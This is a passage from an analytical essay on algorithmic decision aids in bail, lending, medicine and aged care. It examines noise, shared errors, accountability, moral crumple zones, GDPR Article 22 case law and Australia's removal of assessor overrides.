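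Kleinberg and co-authors also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Using this model to decide whom to release would have reduced crime more than the judges did, even though it had learned only from their decisions. Such a model captures what judges usually do with a given type of defendant and leaves out whatever made them depart from that in a particular case.

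The model could still reproduce habits the judges shared. For example, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people accused of minor offences and treated low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Copying this habit would not have improved on the judges' decisions, so the model probably did better because much of the variation it removed was noise.

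The model also removed the judges' private information, some of which may have been useful, so the result only shows that the departures from usual practice did more harm than good overall. This need not be true of every judge. Some of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information that it lacked. The New York result also does not separate the noise within judges from the noise between them, since a model trained on many judges' decisions averages out both.

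Rambachan (2024), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, used the same New York data and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, which is a separate problem from noise. Using a model's decisions where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing all human decisions was better depended on the relative weight given to preventing crime and avoiding detention.

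In simulations by Kleinberg and co-authors, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. A judge who receives the algorithm's output only as advice may remain as inconsistent as before.

### Does advice bring deciders closer together?

John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson ran an experiment in Philadelphia to test whether guidelines lead judges to treat similar defendants more alike, described in the National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (1984). They studied 4,800 bail decisions by 20 judges, then worked with a committee of judges to design a grid that combined the seriousness of the charge with the statistical risk that the defendant would flee or be rearrested. Each position on the grid had a suggested range of bail decisions.

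The researchers randomly assigned 16 judges either to use the grid or to set bail as usual, and collected nearly 2,000 cases between January 1981 and March 1982. Judges with the grid stayed within the suggested range about 75% of the time. The researchers measured consistency by comparing how widely bail amounts varied among people with similarly serious charges, and among people in the same part of the grid. In the foreword, the court's president judge called the greater consistency of guideline decisions "crystal clear". The court adopted the guidelines for all its judges in 1982.

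Assigning judges at random makes this strong evidence in principle, but with only 16 judges, one or two erratic ones in either group could affect the comparison. The measure also somewhat favours the grid, because judges who can see which defendants it groups together will naturally treat them more alike. If the grid omits an important factor, such as a serious illness, part of the gain in consistency may come from judges ignoring that factor.

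Dane County's commissioners set bail that varied less when they had the risk tool's printout. They may have become more consistent, but their decisions were not detectably more accurate.

A larger study measured agreement directly, though not among professionals. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. One group looked at each estimate again, while another also received an algorithm's estimate. Other groups reviewed apartments in pairs. In some of these groups, an algorithm chose pairs that the participant had ranked differently from most people, for example by pricing one apartment above another that most people considered more expensive.

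People who received the algorithm's estimates revised their own more often than those who only reviewed their estimates a second time. Their final estimates were also more accurate and closer to one another. Reviewing the selected pairs had similar but smaller effects. Telling participants that most people disagreed with their ranking made no significant difference, which suggests that the comparison alone made them reconsider.

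Comparing pairs could be useful in public offices because it works even when nobody knows the right answer. Someone marking grant applications, for example, could compare two that their scores had ranked in an unusual order. But the standard is the majority's judgement, so if most assessors share a prejudice, the method may help to spread it. Professionals may also respond less readily than these participants did. A tutorial before the experiment had shown the participants how inaccurate their price estimates were, whereas experienced judges may be more confident in their judgement.

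In real courts, judges differ in how much they use an algorithm. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research in Virginia which found that judges varied widely in their attitudes to risk assessment and in whether and how they followed it. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that judges also vary widely in how often they release low-risk defendants. Kentucky's judges responded very differently to the same recommendation, so a defendant's chance of benefiting depended on the county.

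Studies that report only averages can miss changes in consistency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration after risk tools were introduced, although over half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Judges could become less consistent with one another even as incarceration falls. Suppose that one judge jails 20% of defendants and another 40%. If only the lenient judge follows a tool's advice to release more people, and that judge's rate drops to 10%, their average rate falls from 30% to 25% while the gap between them grows from 20 points to 30.

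When an algorithm is harder to depart from, people should rely on it to a more similar degree, as seems to have happened among Allegheny County's call screeners. Senegal's property tax went further by using a formula to set property values, which made tax rates on similar homes much more uniform. But when people supply the data, as assessors do in Australian aged care, two assessors may still describe the same person differently, and a fixed formula will then produce different results.

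The evidence is thin outside a few tools and places. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues noted in 2024 that little earlier research had examined whether algorithmic advice makes people more consistent. The asylum studies show how much judges disagree but did not test whether advice would reduce that disagreement. The biopsy result is only a baseline too, because the pathologists worked without AI. A convincing study in either field would have to measure how much decision-makers differ from one another with and without the advice, as the Philadelphia experiment did.

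### When everyone makes the same mistake

One advantage of noise is that people who receive a bad decision might get a different one from someone else. They can lose that second chance when decision-makers use the same algorithm.

Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to the same five banks. When loan officers decide alone, each bank wrongly refuses 20% of them, and the banks' mistakes are independent. The banks then adopt the same algorithm, which refuses 10%. In a third arrangement, officers follow the algorithm in a random half of cases and otherwise decide as before.

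| | Wrongly refused by each bank | Refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide alone | 2,000 | about 3 |
| All banks follow the same algorithm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Officers follow it half the time | 1,500 | about 78 |

The algorithm halves the number of wrongful refusals at each bank, but the number of good borrowers who can't get a loan anywhere rises from about 3 to 1,000. When the officers decide alone, each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a good borrower, so the chance that all five do so independently is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. When all five banks follow the same algorithm, a good borrower refused by one bank is refused by the other four as well.

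The example exaggerates the advantage of human deciders because their mistakes are rarely independent. If every loan officer distrusts applicants from the same neighbourhood, those applicants may be rejected by every bank even without an algorithm. The harm from sharing an algorithm therefore depends on how much the people it replaces already agreed with one another. If they often disagreed, the algorithm removes more noise, but it also removes more chances for rejected applicants to be accepted elsewhere.

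The same problem affects second opinions. Suppose three doctors each miss 10% of tumours on a type of scan, independently of one another. All three will miss 1 tumour in 1,000. If they all defer to an AI system that misses 5%, each doctor becomes more accurate, but all three will miss the same 50 tumours in 1,000. A patient who asks for a second or third opinion then gains nothing.

Using one model for every case makes decisions uniform, but they can still depend on an arbitrary choice of model. In the university admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, two models with about the same overall accuracy often gave the same applicant different scores. If the university had used only one of them, its officers could not have known that an equally defensible model would have given a different score.

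### Are shared errors easier to correct?

Defenders of shared algorithms reply that one repeated error is easier to find and fix than many scattered ones. In the care-hours example, once an auditor discovers that the algorithm is always 6 hours too high, the office can subtract 6 from every answer and reduce the algorithm's mean squared error from 36 to 0. Subtracting a fixed number would not help the officials who decide alone, because their average error is already zero and their mean squared error of 100 comes entirely from noise.

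This reply holds only if someone can find out the right answer. In Senegal, licensed assessors valued the same properties independently, which revealed that the formulas overvalued the cheapest homes. A bank has a harder task because it observes repayment only on the loans it approves, a problem known as selective labels. If its algorithm refuses everyone without a permanent address, the bank will never learn which of them would have repaid. Inconsistent loan officers would have approved a few, and those loans would have provided evidence that the rule was wrong.

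*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) develops this point in a theoretical model. When human decisions are noisy, some people who would normally be refused get through by chance, and an algorithm can learn from what happens to them. In the model, an algorithm can remove a human bias from its training data only if the past decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it will reproduce the bias or make it worse. A small amount of noise can be enough, so instead of relying on accidental variation, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

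Errors that affect a small group are also easy to overlook. If an algorithm's output is 6 hours too high for 2% of claimants and correct for everyone else, its average error is 0.12 hours. An auditor who checked the overall average would probably see nothing wrong, even though the error is the same for everyone in that group. To find it, the auditor would have to check the group separately, which requires some idea of which group to check.

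Someone must also be able to correct the error. A bank that rents its algorithm from a supplier may be unable to change it, and an applicant refused five times may not know that all the refusals had the same cause. Uniform errors are probably easier to correct than scattered ones when one agency owns the algorithm, tests it against independent outcomes and can change it quickly. But the same error could last for years if many organisations use an algorithm that none of them controls.

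Eliminating disagreement between officials can also make future errors harder to detect. Kleinberg et al. and Angelova et al. both relied on differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. If every judge had followed the same algorithm, neither team could have used this method to check the algorithm's decisions.

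## Who answers for the decision?

Mistakes are more likely to be corrected when someone has to answer for them, but combining algorithmic and human decisions can make it difficult to hold anyone responsible. The official who signs the decision may not know why the algorithm produced its output, and the people who designed the algorithm may never hear from anyone it affected. Many laws therefore require a person to take part in the decision. Whether this makes anyone more accountable depends on what that person can see and change, and on who questions them afterwards.

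### Where accountability can fail

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires someone identifiable who must explain the decision, can be questioned about it and may face consequences. A combined decision can fail any of these requirements.

In a Dane County bail hearing, the commissioner who signs the order is easy to identify, but other people shaped the recommendation. Analysts chose the nine factors and their points, local officials chose the table that turns scores into recommendations, and clerks entered the defendant's record. If the table leads to a harsh recommendation, the defendant's complaint is against officials who were not in the courtroom. Unlike the commissioner, the assessor who meets an older person in Australian aged care does not choose the outcome, which is the level of support.

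The commissioner can say that the table recommended cash bail, but probably can't explain why a pending charge is worth a particular number of points. The company behind COMPAS could explain its weights but has a commercial reason not to.

People also cannot question a decision they do not know about. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, points out that people may not know that an automated system has made a decision about them. Even if they know and appeal, a reviewer who sees only the same score can do little except repeat the first decision.

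Consequences tend to follow the mistakes that people notice. In bail, those are wrongful releases and rarely wrongful detentions.

### Judges facing re-election

Elections are one way to make judges answer for bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compares 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who did not, using 38,953 bail cases from November 2016 to July 2019. The algorithm recommended detaining 20% of defendants, but judges released about two-thirds of them.

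*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that detentions rose briefly before the vote, with little change in misconduct. It therefore concludes that this kind of public scrutiny will not lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

Although misconduct changed little, the judges might have prevented some that the study couldn't detect. Suppose they detained an additional 10% of the people whom the algorithm recommended detaining. These people make up a fifth of all defendants, so 2 more defendants in every 100 would be in jail. If half of those would otherwise have missed court or been rearrested, total misconduct would fall by only 1 percentage point, which would be hard to detect with 17 judges.

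The timing suggests that the judges were responding to voters. Since voters rarely learn about needless detention, stronger consequences for judges can push them towards detention without making their decisions more accurate.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes responsibility for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

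One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

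Elish objects that the public focused only on the operators in the control room. They did make the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set it off and had kept the reactor running, and the designers had left out the gauge that the operators needed.

She sees the same pattern in a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, and the car's original automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief nevertheless told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that police might seek charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She had been looking down before the crash, but people are bad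 at staying alert while watching a machine when they seldom have to intervene.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several cancer patients massive overdoses, and the *New York Times* blamed a "computer mistake". Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians were not blamed. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had found fault with the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned.

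Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't be used to estimate how often the pattern occurs. She also writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The idea fits some combined decisions better than others. A bail judge knows a lot about the case and can reject the recommendation in a sentence, so it is usually fair to hold the judge responsible for following bad advice. It is less fair to blame a benefits clerk who has two minutes per case and no explanation of the score.

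### Who gets the blame in experiments?

Kentucky's judges behaved as if an official recommendation would shield them from blame, but the public may be less forgiving. In three survey samples, about 4,200 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian in another crash. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others read that an algorithm had recommended either probation or prison.

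In the first two samples, people blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's advice about 9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a judge who decided alone. Rejecting advice to imprison the driver raised blame by about 6 points. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. The differences were smaller in the third sample and could have been due to chance. People also blamed the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Some seemed to think that a judge who followed the advice had failed to use his or her own judgement.

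These results do not refute the blame explanation for Kentucky. That explanation depends on how judges expected people to react, and Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, which may protect judges from blame better than software does. The surveys also covered only one kind of mistake, a release that ended in a death.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) also found that sharing responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce punishment. When someone followed selfish advice, participants attributed slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI system, but they did not punish the decision-maker any less for following the human.

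Experiments on medical negligence have produced clearer differences. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

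Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They included German physicians because courts there rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, whereas US juries consist of laypeople. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with 7 the most favourable rating:

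| | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

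The results give little support to legal scholars' worry that doctors would face more liability if they followed unusual advice from an AI system. For a given dose, US adults in 2020 rated the doctor 1.22 points higher for following the advice than for going against it. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the samples may also have differed in other ways.

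The German results are less uniform. Physicians rated the unusual dose much less favourably when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice, but the advice made no clear difference to their rating of the standard dose. German laypeople showed the opposite pattern. The final analysis included only 248 physicians, which may have been too few to detect a modest effect on ratings of the standard dose.

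Radiologists also seem more likely to be held liable if they disagree with an AI system that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found it, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

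When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from a half to a third.

How a radiologist uses AI can also affect whether jurors find them at fault. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors in which a radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist read it once before seeing the result and again afterwards. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants were apparently responding to the evidence of independent effort.

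None of these mock jurors heard opposing experts or discussed the case with one another, as real jurors would. But if doctors expect juries to react this way, they have a reason to follow an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong. One of the radiology researchers, Grayson Baird, warns that patients will then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. In bail decisions, similar pressure would lead judges to follow recommendations to detain.

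People may also assign blame and payment differently. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research in which people held both the developers and the users of a machine responsible for harm, but expected the developers to pay more. Studies conflict on whether people blame machines more than humans, even for similar driving accidents.

### Does requiring human oversight help?

Governments often promise that a person will check what an algorithm produces. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on this idea. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, while others require that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm or that human involvement be meaningful.

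Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what human oversight policies expect of them. They follow bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice and often fail to notice bias. His more original argument is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm causes harm, a rule meant to protect the public lets the agency and the supplier blame the front-line official who should have caught the mistake, making that official a "moral crumple zone".

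He would put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Allegheny County's call screeners departed from the score more often when it was wrong, and a minority of bail judges improved on the algorithm's ranking. Green's second argument is consistent with this evidence, because an agency that has never tested its overseers has no grounds for offering them as a safeguard, even if some of them are good.

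An official who is poor at spotting errors can still be useful once someone complains. The person contesting the decision can supply facts that the algorithm lacked, and a named official with the power to change the decision can act on them. Correcting the decision is itself a consequence in Bovens's sense.

Suppose that an algorithm makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. An official who spends two minutes on every case needs about 333 hours, and only 1 case in 20 contains an error. If the office reviews only appeals, and half of the people with wrong decisions appeal along with 2% of the others, there will be 250 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. The official can then spend 45 minutes on each appeal in the same 333 hours, and more than half of the appeals involve an error, so the errors are much easier to find.

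Relying on appeals leaves the other 250 people with wrong decisions without help. They may not know that an algorithm was involved, or may lack the time, language or confidence to object. An appeal system therefore complements the tests that Green wants before adoption, but can't replace them. Appeals also work only if the official can find out what went wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

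Human review failed badly in the Dutch childcare benefits system. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax administration, which pays the benefits, began using an algorithm in 2013 to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud. A civil servant manually checked the applications with high scores but received no information about why the scores were high.

An official in that position has a file and a warning but doesn't know what the warning refers to. If the file looks fine, the official can't tell whether the algorithm was wrong or they have missed something. The safest response is to keep looking for faults, and they will probably find one in a long form about childcare hours, income and payments.

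The reason for a high score could itself have been objectionable. One factor in the model was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher scores. An official who knew this could have objected that nationality has no bearing on whether a family's paperwork is in order, but officials who saw only the result had no basis for raising that objection.

The administration took an all-or-nothing approach, so a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could mean that parents had to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Many parents could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. The administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families, some of whom lost their homes.

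An algorithm was only part of this. Parliament had supported tough action against benefit fraud, officials also targeted families through ordinary investigations, and the courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. This history is also a problem for Green's proposal, because democratic approval does little to protect people whom a majority already suspects.

The affair fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only loosely, because the parents suffered most and ministers, rather than the civil servants who checked the files, faced the main political consequences. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice". Mark Rutte, the prime minister, also led the next government.

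### What counts as a human decision in law?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A separate EU directive covers police and criminal courts.

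The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could employ someone to approve whatever the algorithm produces. Guidelines from European data protection authorities address this by requiring human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch checks look doubtful by that standard, even though a person opened every flagged file.

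Another loophole arises when one organisation calculates a score and a second makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA then declined to tell her how it had weighed her data. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither organisation could have given the woman a useful explanation, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. The ruling makes it harder for the designer of a score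 to leave all responsibility with the last person to handle the case.

It is less clear how anyone would prove that a bank draws strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. But a bank that examined every application independently might also refuse most people with low scores, so a high refusal rate among them doesn't prove that the bank relied on the score.

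In February 2025 the Court ruled on the right to an explanation, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. The Court ruled that people in this position are entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It may be enough to tell them how different data would have changed the result, for example that an applicant would have qualified with one fewer unpaid bill. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

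In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. Under this wording, a company could rely on a contract to justify automation even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal is part of a package on data law. The AI amendments of July 2026 were separate and did not change Article 22.

The EU's AI Act regulates how a system is designed rather than identifying who made a particular decision. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and courts, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision.

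These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced to six years in prison objected that the judge had considered his COMPAS score. He argued that he couldn't properly challenge the score because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores, but not as the deciding factor. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must warn them about its limitations.

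Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, European law gives the affected person a right to an explanation, while *Loomis* mainly gives the judge a warning. An experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues with hiring and lending professionals suggests that warnings may not achieve much. The requirement to give reasons independent of the score could be more useful, but a judge can nearly always find another reason in the file for a sentence the score has already suggested.

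### Can records show whether a review was meaningful?

TechDispatch calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, although it does not offer this as a legal test. Improvement is hard to observe directly, but an auditor can use an office's records to check whether the conditions for a meaningful review existed.

Computer logs can record when an official opened and closed a case. Someone who handles 120 cases in a seven-hour day averages three and a half minutes on each, and can't have read many 30-page files. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises a newspaper interview in which Green made a similar point about tight schedules and heavy caseloads. A short time can rule out a careful review, but a long one doesn't prove that a careful review took place, because the official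 may have left the case open while doing something else.

An office can record what information the official had by keeping a copy of the screen and a log of the documents opened. In the Netherlands, the copy would have immediately shown that the screen gave no reason for the high score. An auditor should also check whether the official had anything that the algorithm lacked, such as a letter from the applicant. Without such information, the official can still correct an obvious mistake but can't add new facts to the decision.

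**Authority.** Written rules show whether an official may depart from the recommendation, but practice can differ. If an override requires a supervisor's approval, the records should show how often officials ask and how often the supervisor refuses. An approval requirement isn't necessarily a bad sign, since screeners in Allegheny County need approval and still override. It is more worrying if overrides count against an official's performance or if none has survived review.

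An official's override rate becomes informative when the auditor knows which recommendations were wrong. Suppose independent experts recheck 1,000 cases and find 50 bad recommendations. An official who overrode none of the 1,000 caught none of the 50, so the review achieved nothing in those cases. If the experts had found no bad recommendations, overriding none would have been correct. When an auditor can't establish the right answers, a very low rate is only a reason to look more closely.

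An auditor can compare an official's written reasons with the file and look for identical wording in different cases. Officials should have to give reasons for following a recommendation as well as for overriding it. If only overrides require an explanation, agreeing is less work, which may partly explain what happened in Kentucky. Written reasons can still be misleading, as the bail judges' accounts of their own decisions were in the 1975 study. The auditor therefore has to check, across many cases, whether the factors an official cites actually affect that official's decisions.

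## What happens to professional judgement?

Professionals who work with an algorithm can lose authority if they are not allowed to depart from its result. They can lose the chance to exercise judgement if their job shrinks to entering data or confirming an output. They can also lose skills they seldom use. Each loss can happen without the others. An assessor with no say over the outcome may still have to judge how frail someone is, while a doctor who is free to ignore an AI system may gradually get worse at working without it.

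### Lost authority in Australian home care

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home apply to a programme called Support at Home. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set their level of funding, and the assessors who interview them cannot change it.

The assessor enters the person's answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The form includes 11 clinically validated questionnaires, on topics such as mobility, memory and depression, which assessors use as needed. Another official, the assessment delegate, then issues the decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of emails and briefing notes released under freedom of information law, outlines the calculation. The calculation takes into account what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding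 factors" that make a case more complex than others like it.

According to the Hindustan Times article *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets their priority, which affects how long they wait.

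HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reported that official guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result. A revised manual, due out the day before the new system began, limited overrides to residential care and a few short-term services, such as end-of-life care. If the tool gave someone level 3 for ongoing home support, an assessor who thought they needed level 4 now had to accept the lower level. The department reasoned that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 defines each level so strictly that nobody may recommend or approve a different one.

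The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence given to a Senate hearing that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. If so, the May 2025 guidance described a power that the government had already decided to remove.

The form still lets assessors override the result in the permitted cases. They must give a reason for overriding it but not for accepting it. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and raise any improper use with them as part of managing their contracts.

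### Why the department removed the override

The department's main argument was consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs had received very different support, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, then the highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions.

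A gap that wide suggests noise, but the figures don't measure it, because applicants in one place may be older or sicker than applicants in another. To find out how much the results depended on the assessor, the department would have had to send several assessors to the same people, or assign similar people to assessors at random. Pugh's argument was about cost as well as consistency. Pugh said that the old system had sometimes given people more funding than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent packages.

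A fixed formula cannot stop assessors from recording the same person differently. They conduct about 24% of assessments by telephone, which gives them less to observe.

Professional judgement remained part of the system after the override was removed. According to the Hindustan Times article, the algorithm reflects experts' estimates of how much support people would need, based on their assessment answers. A better method, according to the article, would have been to check which services led to good outcomes. The new system has therefore replaced the judgement of an individual assessor with the earlier, pooled judgement of experts who never met the applicant. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argues that automation shifts discretion in this way, from caseworkers to the people who design the system.

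Pooled judgement is usually less noisy, but it leaves out private information. Assessors can write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use these notes. Suppose an assessor notes that the daughter who provides most of a person's care is about to move abroad. The note could influence the support plan, which the assessor writes afterwards, but it wouldn't change the funding unless a coded answer also reflected it.

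The department has pointed out that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the pilot data, mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said such a system should operate for a period without affecting anyone's funding. Its remit did not include whether the system could work without a human decision-maker.

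Taylor Fry also found that fewer than 3% of the 22,000 participants, or at most about 660 people, had completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression. It thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for them. Even so, the pilot provided much less evidence about people with these needs than about participants overall. The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. A larger set of assessments can show how often different needs occur together, but judging whether a funding level is adequate also requires measuring what happens to the people who receive it.

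### Who is responsible for a wrong result?

The official Julia Atkinson told the hearing that delegates were there to check that assessors had filled in the tool properly. She said the algorithm's outcome "is not the decision taken by the assessor". The assessor's decision, she said, is to run the algorithm and confirm that the information is accurate. Pugh added that the tool was "only as strong as the information entered into it".

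A department spokesperson similarly told journalists that the algorithm relies on assessors' advice. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* described this as an attempt to blame assessors for errors they were forbidden to correct. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the algorithm's output could be "entirely wrong" even when an assessor's input was right.

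Errors can come from the assessor's entries or from the formula. In Senegal's property census, officials recorded features of houses so badly that the extra data made valuations less accurate. When a result is disputed in Australia, a second assessor could repeat the interview without seeing the first set of answers. If the new answers lead to a suitable level, the original entries were probably wrong. If the answers are the same and the level still looks wrong, the problem is more likely to be in the formula. If the department relies on its argument without such a check, assessors may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a formula they can't change.

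### What the reviews show

A person who disagrees with a decision has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to review it. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that there were 989 requests between the tool becoming mandatory and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25.

The department had finalised 606 of these requests. It upheld the original decision in 92 cases and changed or cancelled it in 132. Applicants withdrew 215, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. Liao doesn't say what happened to the remaining 65.

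The department changed 22% of the decisions in finalised cases, but 59% of those where it either upheld or changed the decision. Neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a poor decision, and a changed decision may reflect corrected entries or new information. If assessors were still completing more than 200,000 assessments a year, there would have been slightly less than one request per 100 assessments. But a low rate of requests doesn't mean that most results are right, since frail people may lack the energy to challenge a decision or may not know what to challenge.

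### The Ombudsman's report

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he also found that existing law does not allow assessors to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate.

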